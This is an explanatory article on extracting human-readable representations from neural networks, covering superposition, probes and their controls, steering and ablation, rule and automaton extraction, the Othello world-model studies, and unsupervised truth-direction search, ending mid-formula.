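# Extracting human-readable representations from trained neural networks

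## What makes a network's internal state readable

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. During training, an automatic procedure runs the program on a large number of examples and adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic slightly each time to improve the outputs. Nobody decides what any single number should stand for. A language model writes grammatical sentences, but its developers can inspect every number in it without finding a written rule of grammar.

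Extracting human-readable representations means turning the numbers that make up a network's internal state into something a person can understand and check, such as a rule, a label, a list of words or a few sentences. Researchers do this to find out how a network arrives at its outputs and to look for faults that do not show in those outputs.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. They hold what the network has learned in general and stay the same for every input. An activation holds information about a particular input. It is a list of numbers that the network computes at one layer (one stage of the computation) for one position in that input.

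Most current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the computation in a form that most later work has taken over:

- The model looks up a starting list of numbers, the embedding, for each token.
- Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads, one kind of component, bring in information from other positions in the text. The other main kind, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 such layers.
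- After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of weights, converts the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score makes that token a likely next word.

The running list is the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the end of the process is

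scores = W_U · h_final,

where h_final is the last activation and W_U the unembedding matrix. Given "Yesterday she walked to the station and", a competent model ends with a high score for "bought" and a low one for "buys".

Only the last activation comes with a translation into words, but the earlier ones hold most of what a researcher would like to know. The residual stream has hundreds of numbers per position in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and reading them one at a time doesn't help. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically even though every number has changed, so an individual number need not mean anything.

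### Why single units are hard to read

The MLP is a little easier to read. Each of its units, called neurons, passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives researchers some reason to expect one neuron to stand for one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves, but reports that such clean matches seem rare in large language models. More often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

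A network's internal state is hard to read partly because information is spread over many units. Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers could decode what task an animal was doing from a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, even after excluding every neuron that individually responded to the task. Hu and colleagues also cite exceptions in image networks, where manipulating certain single units does change behaviour. They advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

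The usual alternative to the neuron is the feature: a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property. If the directions for "past tense" and "about trains" are w₁ and w₂, a passage with both properties has an activation close to

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where f₁ and f₂ measure how strongly each property is present. This is an assumption about networks (the linear representation hypothesis), though one with a good deal of experimental support.

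Directions bring a complication of their own. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, yet a network can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap. This is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features and a single number to store them in. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability p. The network stores

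h = f₁ − f₂.

A positive value of h then means that the first feature is present, a negative value means that the second is, and zero means that neither is. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature appears in 1 of every 100 inputs, the rule fails on 1 in 10,000. It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variation, or about 99% in this case.

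The trick depends on the features being rare and on the "if positive, if negative" step. The best purely linear formula recovers only half the variation of each feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a property may be present even when a linear test fails to find it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were common, the network represented only the two most important. When the features were rare, it also represented others along overlapping directions, with some interference between them.

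The same researchers call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to large models. One reason to think it does is that, as *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes, a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence than they look. If two features each align with one neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't overlap.

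### Encoded, used, reportable, readable

People who describe what is "in" a network often conflate four claims that need separate evidence. Information is encoded if someone can decode it from the activation, and used if it affects the output. It is reportable if the model can state it, and readable if a person can understand the description a researcher has extracted. Verb tense is a convenient example for all four, because a model continuing a past-tense story has to stay in that tense and normally does so without mentioning it.

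In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two open models of seven to eight billion weights. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from activations. The best probe for tense reached an F1 score of 1.0 on both models, which means it made no errors of either kind, so both models plainly encode tense. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a word like "drove" reveals the tense by itself, and probes already scored above 0.9 on the embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

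To show that a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. There are three common ways to do so:

- Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation: h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- Ablation takes something out. For a direction v of length one, h becomes h − (h·v)v, which leaves nothing along v. A cruder version sets the whole output of a component to zero.
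- Patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with the corresponding one from a run on a different input.

Klerings and colleagues computed a direction for each tense and steered two models by adding it to the residual stream at one layer each time the model was about to produce a token. When asked for any sentence, the models produced a well-formed one in the intended tense 94% and 96% of the time. When they had to repeat or transform a given sentence, the best result for tense was 73%. These figures all come from the most effective layer and strength in a search over many, so they show what adding the direction can do under favourable conditions but do not establish that the models ordinarily rely on it to choose their verbs.

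Hu and colleagues describe a further weakness of interventions. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's contribution with the rest of the network's response to its loss. An intervention can thus show that a component matters without showing what it does.

Probes can read information from layers where changing it doesn't affect the output, and can miss information that does affect it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tracked a model's estimate of how expert its conversation partner was. A probe read this estimate best at layer 8, but changing it affected the output only from around layer 36. That result rests on one model and 28 synthetic conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in a transformer that counts objects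 in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

Testing the third claim, that the model can report the information, requires a different experiment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gave a model the same passage after one of two questions. One asked for the next word, which had to be in the past tense, and the other asked when the events took place. The researchers read the activations with a lens, a fixed map that turns an intermediate activation into a ranked list of words. The lens they used lists words the model is disposed to say. "Past" appeared near the top of the list while the model was still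 reading the passage if the question was about when the events took place, but never under the next-word question, even though the model's prediction was in the right tense.

So the model used the tense both times, and only put it into a form it could state when the question required it. This part of the tense example relies on a readout, but an intervention in the same study makes a similar point. On Spanish passages, the researchers swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, though, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the contrast was nearly complete. Whatever kept the continuation in Spanish was separate from what the model used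 to name the language.

A network's internal state is readable when a person can tell what it represents. The past-tense direction that Klerings and colleagues computed is a list of several thousand numbers. It works for steering, but no one could tell from looking at the numbers that they relate to verbs. The researchers could name the direction because they started from sentences already labelled by tense. They also plotted one model's activations along the directions for past, present and future, and the sentences fell into three clearly separate clusters. Plotting made this pattern visible without changing the activations.

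### Fidelity and faithfulness

An extracted description can be easy to read but wrong, so it needs to be checked against the network. Researchers use two standards, which are easy to confuse.

Fidelity is how often the description gives the same output as the network. For a description g of a network f, tested on N inputs, fidelity is the number of inputs on which g(x) = f(x), divided by N. It does not depend on whether the outputs are correct, so a description with high fidelity also reproduces the network's mistakes.

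An explanation is faithful if it states what the network actually represents or does, not just something plausible. Suppose a network decides that a sentence is in the past tense by looking for words like "yesterday", and someone extracts the rule "the verb has a past-tense ending". On a collection of sentences where the two always occur together, the rule agrees with the network every time, so it has perfect fidelity even though it is unfaithful. A sentence with the ending but without "yesterday" would show the difference. Shi and colleagues base their strictest standard on tests of this kind, requiring the explanation to predict what happens both inside the network and in its output, in altered cases that were not used to construct it.

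Fidelity is much easier to measure than faithfulness because it requires only inputs and outputs. Measuring faithfulness usually requires steering, ablation or patching, which have the limits already described.

### Choices in extracting a description

Researchers must choose whether to describe the whole network or a single activation. A description of the whole network, such as a set of rules, applies to inputs nobody has tried yet, and its fidelity is straightforward to compute. But a large model does so many things that a complete description would be as hard to understand as the weights. A description of one activation is short and can be quite specific about what the model represents at that point in the text, but it may not apply to the next sentence.

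Another choice is whether to name the concept beforehand. Testing for a chosen concept requires labelled examples and gives a definite answer with an error rate, but it can miss everything else. A probe for tense will not show that the model also represents the passage as a parody. Searching without a chosen concept can find things nobody thought to look for, but the difficulty then comes at the end, when someone must work out what has been found without labels to check against.

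The form of the output matters as much. The second column below shows what the output might look like in each form for a story told in the past tense.

| Output | For a past-tense story | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | "If the story's verbs so far are past tense, the next one is too" | Anyone can apply it to new text and compare the result with the network's | Hard to obtain for large networks; may match the output by a different route |
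| Label | "past", probability 0.98 | Easy to score against known answers | Limited to categories that someone has chosen |
| Word list | "past", "earlier", "was" | Quick, and needs no labelled examples | Leaves out how the words relate; handles concepts of several words badly |
| Sentences | "A narrator recounts a finished journey, and the next verb should be past tense" | Can express relations and detail | Can be fluent and false |

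*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-standing trade-off between open-ended search and plain language. Lenses and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few features from a large learned set, need no labels, but they can express a finding only as a weighted sum of fixed items, which a person or another model often has to interpret. Verbalizers, language models trained to describe an activation in sentences, produce descriptions that are easy to read, but most were trained on cases where researchers already knew the right description and had to generalise from those.

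Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a verbalizer that learns without such answers. Because it can write full sentences, it can also confabulate, and some of its explanations contain fluent claims that are false or have no basis in the activation. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation may get the dynasty right but add that the text mentions a particular king when it does not.

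## Extracting rules and automata from small networks

The oldest approach to making a trained network readable replaces the whole network with rules, such as "if at least two of these three conditions hold, answer yes". *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces this work back to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant devised a routine for explaining a simple network's conclusions. Most of the networks used in later work were small by today's standards and sorted inputs into a few classes.

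*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard division of extraction methods into decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic. Decompositional methods derive a rule for each unit in the network and then combine the rules. Pedagogical methods look for rules that connect the network's inputs to its outputs. Because they don't examine the network's internals, they can show that the rules reproduce its outputs (fidelity) but not that the rules describe how it computes them (faithfulness). Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

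### Opening the network: M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe the best-known decompositional method in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. Each unit in their networks adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias. Its output is close to 1 if the total is well above zero and close to 0 if the total is well below zero. Treating the output as exactly 1 or 0 makes the unit a yes/no rule, and the task is then to find which combinations of inputs switch it on.

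Earlier methods listed every sufficient combination of conditions, and these lists quickly became unmanageably long. Towell and Shavlik instead looked for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". This form includes "and" (M = N) and "or" (M = 1) as special cases, and it can be far shorter than a list. For example, expressing "at least 5 of these 10" takes 252 rules if each can only join conditions with "and".

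The extraction has six steps:

1. For each unit, group the incoming links by weight, merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove any group that can never change whether the unit is on, or that the network never needs to classify a training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which units switch on.
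5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights and threshold with a simple count.

Take a unit with five binary inputs, weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 0.1 and −0.1, and a bias of −3, which is active when its total is above zero. The first three weights form one group with an average of 2.0. The last two are 0.2 apart, so they form another, with an average of 0, and drop out. If k of the first three inputs are on, the total is now

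2k − 3,

which is −3, −1, 1 or 3 for k = 0, 1, 2 or 3. The unit is therefore active when at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are on.

Averaging changed the weights, so the rule still needs checking against the original unit. The two dropped inputs can raise or lower the total by at most 0.1. With at most one of the first three inputs on, the original total is at most 2.1 − 3 + 0.1 = −0.8. With at least two on, it is at least 1.9 + 2.0 − 3 − 0.1 = 0.8. So the dropped inputs never change the answer, and the rule agrees with the unit on all 32 possible inputs.

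This works because there are only two small weights. Forty inputs with a weight of 0.1 each could add 4 to the total, enough to switch the unit on by themselves. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between their rules and their networks to many small weights acting together.

They also built the networks in a way that made rules easier to extract. Their system, KBANN, starts from rules written by people. It creates units for the conditions and conclusions in those rules, gives the corresponding links large weights, adds other links with small weights, and trains the network on examples. Each unit therefore has a name before training begins, and the extracted rules can reuse that name as long as training has not changed what the unit stands for.

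One of their tests was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start the reading of a gene. The data consisted of 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides (the letters A, G, T and C), half of them promoters. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required exact matches and recognised none of the promoters. After training, Towell and Shavlik extracted nine rules from a network of about 3,000 links. One of these rules is satisfied by any three of five listed nucleotides near a binding site. The starting rules had also required a particular twist in the DNA, but the network learned to ignore it. The extracted rules leave this condition out, so a biologist can see that the network doesn't use it and dispute the omission.

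Fidelity on the training examples was 99% for promoters and 93% for a second DNA task. On the examples that the networks got wrong, the rules gave the same answer as the networks only 10% and 31% of the time, so someone who extracts rules to find a network's faults would miss most of them.

The success may also depend a good deal on the problem. Towell and Shavlik suggest that a promoter works if enough chemical bonds form, regardless of which ones, and this is itself an M-of-N rule. Donoho and Rendell, in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, point to a system that revised the starting rules directly, without a network, but allowed them to take M-of-N form. Its results on promoters were comparable to KBANN's. They conclude that KBANN's strength may come from the change of representation, with the network just one way to make that change.

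### Querying the network: TREPAN

KBANN's extraction method needs a network whose units already mean something. Craven and Shavlik dropped this requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* by treating the network as a black box. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a class.

TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and takes the network's answers, right or wrong, as what the tree must reproduce. It then repeatedly picks the node where a further test could improve fidelity the most, using the score

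share of inputs reaching the node × (1 − fidelity at the node).

A node that 40% of inputs reach, with fidelity 0.9, scores 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with fidelity 0.5, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first. To choose a node's test, the algorithm starts from the best single condition and tries adding others to make an M-of-N test.

An ordinary tree learner runs short of data at the lower nodes because few training examples reach them. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests leading to a node and uses the network to classify them, until it has at least 1,000 cases. It draws each feature's value separately, so some of these inputs may combine values that never occur together. It stops expanding a node when the network puts nearly all inputs there in the same class, and Craven and Shavlik also capped the whole tree at 15 tests.

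They measured the results on examples used neither for training nor for extraction:

| Task | Examples | Fidelity | Tests in the tree (average) | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 94.1% | 11.8 | 84.5% | 81.8% |
| Promoters (larger set) | 468 | 85.7% | 9.2 | 90.6% | 87.6% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 92.4% | 10.0 | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 95.9% | 11.2 | 92.2% | 90.8% |

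For protein-coding DNA, a conventional algorithm that learned directly from the data produced a tree with 155 tests, which was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's tree with 10. But TREPAN's fidelity to the network was limited on promoters, where the tree and the network disagree on one sequence in seven, and the tree does not show which ones.

### Automata from recurrent networks

Rules and trees suit inputs with a fixed number of features. Recurrent neural networks read sequences of any length, one symbol at a time. After each symbol x they update a state vector h, a list of numbers whose length stays the same:

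h_new = g(h_old, x).

The readable counterpart is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol, and a set of states in which it accepts the sequence. An automaton that accepts only strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. The fourth records that three 0s in a row have occurred, and the automaton never leaves it.

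Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, observed that the state vectors of a trained network tend to form clusters, and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. To find the clusters, they divided the output range of each neuron into q equal intervals, which splits the state space of N neurons into qᴺ boxes. Starting from the network's initial state, they then fed it each symbol in turn. Each box reached for the first time became a new automaton state, while returning to an earlier box only added a transition. When no transitions were missing, they used a standard procedure to merge states that behave identically. In their example with two neurons and three intervals each, the search visits six of the nine boxes and yields an automaton for the "no three 0s" language.

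Different values of q can yield different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest one that classifies all the training strings correctly. They tested this on a language defined by a random 10-state automaton, using 25 networks of eight neurons, each trained on 1,000 strings. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% and the smallest automata misclassified 0.02%.

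These figures compare the networks and the automata with the true language, not with each other. Because each string has only two possible answers, this gap in error means the automata disagreed with the networks on at least 4.5% of strings, so their average fidelity there cannot have been much above 95%. The networks' states drift as a string gets longer, and the automata do not reproduce this drift.

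Zhou argues that results like these mix up two goals, fidelity to the network and accuracy. When a network misclassifies an input, the extracted rules can either repeat the error, which raises fidelity, or correct it, which raises accuracy. Correcting it is better for someone who wants a good classifier, but not for someone who wants to understand the network, since rules that outperform the network don't describe how it works.

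### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dividing the state space into boxes in advance works for networks with eight neurons but not for much larger ones. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried it on larger networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, dividing each neuron's range into just two intervals. After 1,000 seconds, the extracted automata were still incomplete and often had over 60,000 states.

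Their alternative uses L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher that answers two types of question. One type, the membership query, is whether the language includes a given string, and here the network answers by classifying the string. L* uses the answers to determine which strings must lead to different states. In the "no three 0s" language, "0" and "00" are both acceptable, but adding another 0 to each makes only the second unacceptable, so they must lead to different states.

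An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string and, if not, returns a counterexample. Nobody can check infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer. They keep a second, very coarse automaton, made by partitioning the network's state space, and search for strings on which it conflicts with the proposal. They then run the network on the conflicting string to find which automaton is wrong. If the proposal is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the partition is wrong, the method splits one of its regions and searches again. Every state in the extracted automaton is therefore required by the network's outputs, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

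In one set of tests, Weiss and colleagues trained nine networks on random languages over a three-letter alphabet, each requiring an automaton with 10 states. Within 30 seconds, the method extracted automata with 10 or 11 states from eight of the networks and one with 155 states from the ninth. On average, the automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even at a length of 1,000.

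The method failed on some networks. One had been trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign, but it never found a usable automaton. After about three minutes, it proposed one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned. They report that such cases are common among networks with perfect test scores.

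### Where the approach met its limits

Rule sets with high fidelity tend to be long. Towell and Shavlik also ran a version of the older method that lists sufficient combinations, and on promoters it needed 322 rules to reach a fidelity of 87%. They cite an earlier study that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Craven and Shavlik kept their trees small by capping their size, and they acknowledge that some networks may require very large trees. Zhou adds that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in general.

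The difficulty of extraction grows steeply with the size of the network. A unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ possible combinations of links. Fifty neurons with two intervals each give 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a million billion, and a transformer's residual stream has many more than fifty dimensions. To keep the problem manageable, researchers have limited how many clusters may form or how much of the state space they explore, but these shortcuts may lower fidelity, according to *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*.

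A short, accurate rule is still hard to understand if its conditions mean nothing to the reader. A biologist can interpret "three of these five nucleotides", but "at least 40 of these 60 pixels are dark" doesn't explain what an image classifier has recognised, and the rule may no longer hold if the picture moves slightly to the left. A useful description would have to mention edges, wheels or faces, which exist, if at all, as patterns across the network's internal units. KBANN's internal units had names because people supplied them in advance, but the internal units of an ordinary network have none.

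The form of the description also limits what it can capture. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise strings with balanced parentheses, and each automaton they extracted was correct only up to some depth of nesting. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, because that requires unlimited counting. A short program can do it with one counter that goes up at each opening parenthesis and down at each closing one. The string is balanced if the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. Program synthesis from a trained network means searching for a program like this that reproduces the network's behaviour. Such programs are shorter than automata but harder to check. A computer can always decide whether two finite automata accept the same strings, but no general procedure can do this for every pair of programs.

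Transformers are harder to extract automata from, because they don't compress what they have read into one state vector of fixed length. Their attention heads can go back to every earlier position, so the amount of stored information grows with the text. Membership queries still work, since they need only inputs and outputs. The equivalence check does not carry over directly, because it partitions the space of a single state vector. The simplest substitute is to search random strings for counterexamples, which Weiss and colleagues tried on their two parenthesis networks. Random sampling led to automata that handled nesting only to depths of 2 and 3, whereas their own method reached a depth of 8 on both. Random sampling also failed to find an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted.

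## Testing activations for a chosen concept

Rule extraction becomes impractical for large networks, but researchers can still choose one concept and test whether the activations contain it. They usually do this with a probe, like the ones Klerings and colleagues trained for verb tense. Most probes are linear, so they score an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers.

### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to tell whether a statement is true. They worked with four language models of two to nine billion weights and followed the usual steps:

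1. Choose the concept, here truth.
2. Collect labelled inputs, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and similar sentences that name the wrong country (false).
3. Run the model on each input and record the activation at every layer. Poulis and colleagues took it from the final full stop, the only position that can draw on the whole sentence.
4. Fit a separate classifier at each layer.
5. Test it on inputs of a different kind, here negated sentences and arithmetic. More sentences from the same template would not expose a probe that relies on some quirk of the template.

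The classifier is a logistic formula. If h is an activation and μ the average of all the training activations, the probability that the statement is true is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1.5, 0.5), the weighted sum would be 2.5 and p would be about 0.92. Since w has one weight for each number in the activation, it is also a direction in activation space that a researcher can use for steering or ablation.

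Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the examples well but scores the negative ones higher.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which are closely related to linear probes, in 2018. To get a vector for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, and takes the direction v perpendicular to the boundary. To measure how much "striped" counts towards "zebra", the researcher then calculates, for many zebra pictures, whether a tiny step along v would raise the network's "zebra" score. The measure is the share of pictures for which the score would rise. A single vector from a word lens can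 also serve as a linear probe, without labelled examples.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself trained, so if it is flexible enough and has enough examples, it can learn a task from any activation that preserves the input, whether or not the network has computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score comes from its own learning.

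Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might be number 37 in every sentence. These tags follow no rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

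A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% with meaningless tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two look equally good on the real task alone, but the larger probe did almost as well with meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

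Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

To apply a random tag, a probe must first recognise the word, and it does so from the activation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore disputes that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. It describes a probe that looked the most selective by other tests but still scored 74% on random tags. Low selectivity is better interpreted as leaving open what the probe has picked up, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets it.

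Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, leaving position as the only useful information. All 50 probes in the main comparison outperform this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

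### Removing the information

Even a selective probe only shows that a network encodes a property. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network also uses the property by deleting it and checking whether the network gets worse at its task. The paper studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them.

Deleting one direction rarely removes a property completely, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used from every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe was more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the cleaned activations to BERT's final word-prediction step. For comparison, they removed the same number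 of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
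| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could find where phrases start, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's word predictions, so its last step does not seem to depend on it. An earlier layer may still have used it, as Elazar and colleagues point out. BERT's input in this experiment also included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so there may be a small effect.

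The fall to 7.1% is much weaker evidence about grammatical relations than it appears, because randomly deleting up to 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations causes nearly as large a fall. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property that BERT encodes in another way could survive.

### The Othello network

A small network trained on the board game Othello has become the standard case for these questions, because researchers can always compute the right answer. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

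In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network was given only lists of squares, without the board or the rules, and was trained to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

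Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got 20.4% to 23.1% of squares wrong, depending on the layer, which is not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

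*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the non-linear probe in this study might itself be working out the board from the moves. Two results count against this. The same kind of probe's error rate never fell below 25.4% on the random network, even though that network's activations also retain some information about the moves. More importantly, Li and colleagues adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe reported a different state for one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

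Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels. They called each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. In their own runs, the lowest error at any layer was:

| Labels | Probe | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 1.3% |
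| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.4% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is then black exactly when

m × t = 1.

The sign of the product of m and t determines the colour. A network can store m and t along two directions, but no weighted sum of them has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe for colour therefore fails, even though the activations contain the information needed to work it out. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining m and t.

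The network's encoding suits its task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that deciding whether a move is legal only requires knowing whose disc is whose. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess networks. So the representation seemed non-linear partly because of the terms the experimenters used. When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or the researcher may have defined the concept in the wrong terms, and the score alone doesn't distinguish between these.

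The new labels also made the network easier to control. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding one vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), deleting two directions per square reduced the accuracy of a newly trained linear probe from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options. This suggests that the layer tested holds no second linear copy of the board.

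Still, the board explains only part of what the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes find the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changes the predictions in late positions, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

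### Searching for a truth direction

Nobody has an answer key for what a language model takes to be true, and on hard questions people may not know the answers themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without labels. They turned each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". From each activation they subtracted the average for its answer word, so that the difference between "yes" and "no" would not dominate. They then searched for a probe whose probabilities for the two versions, p₊ and p₋, minimise

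(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

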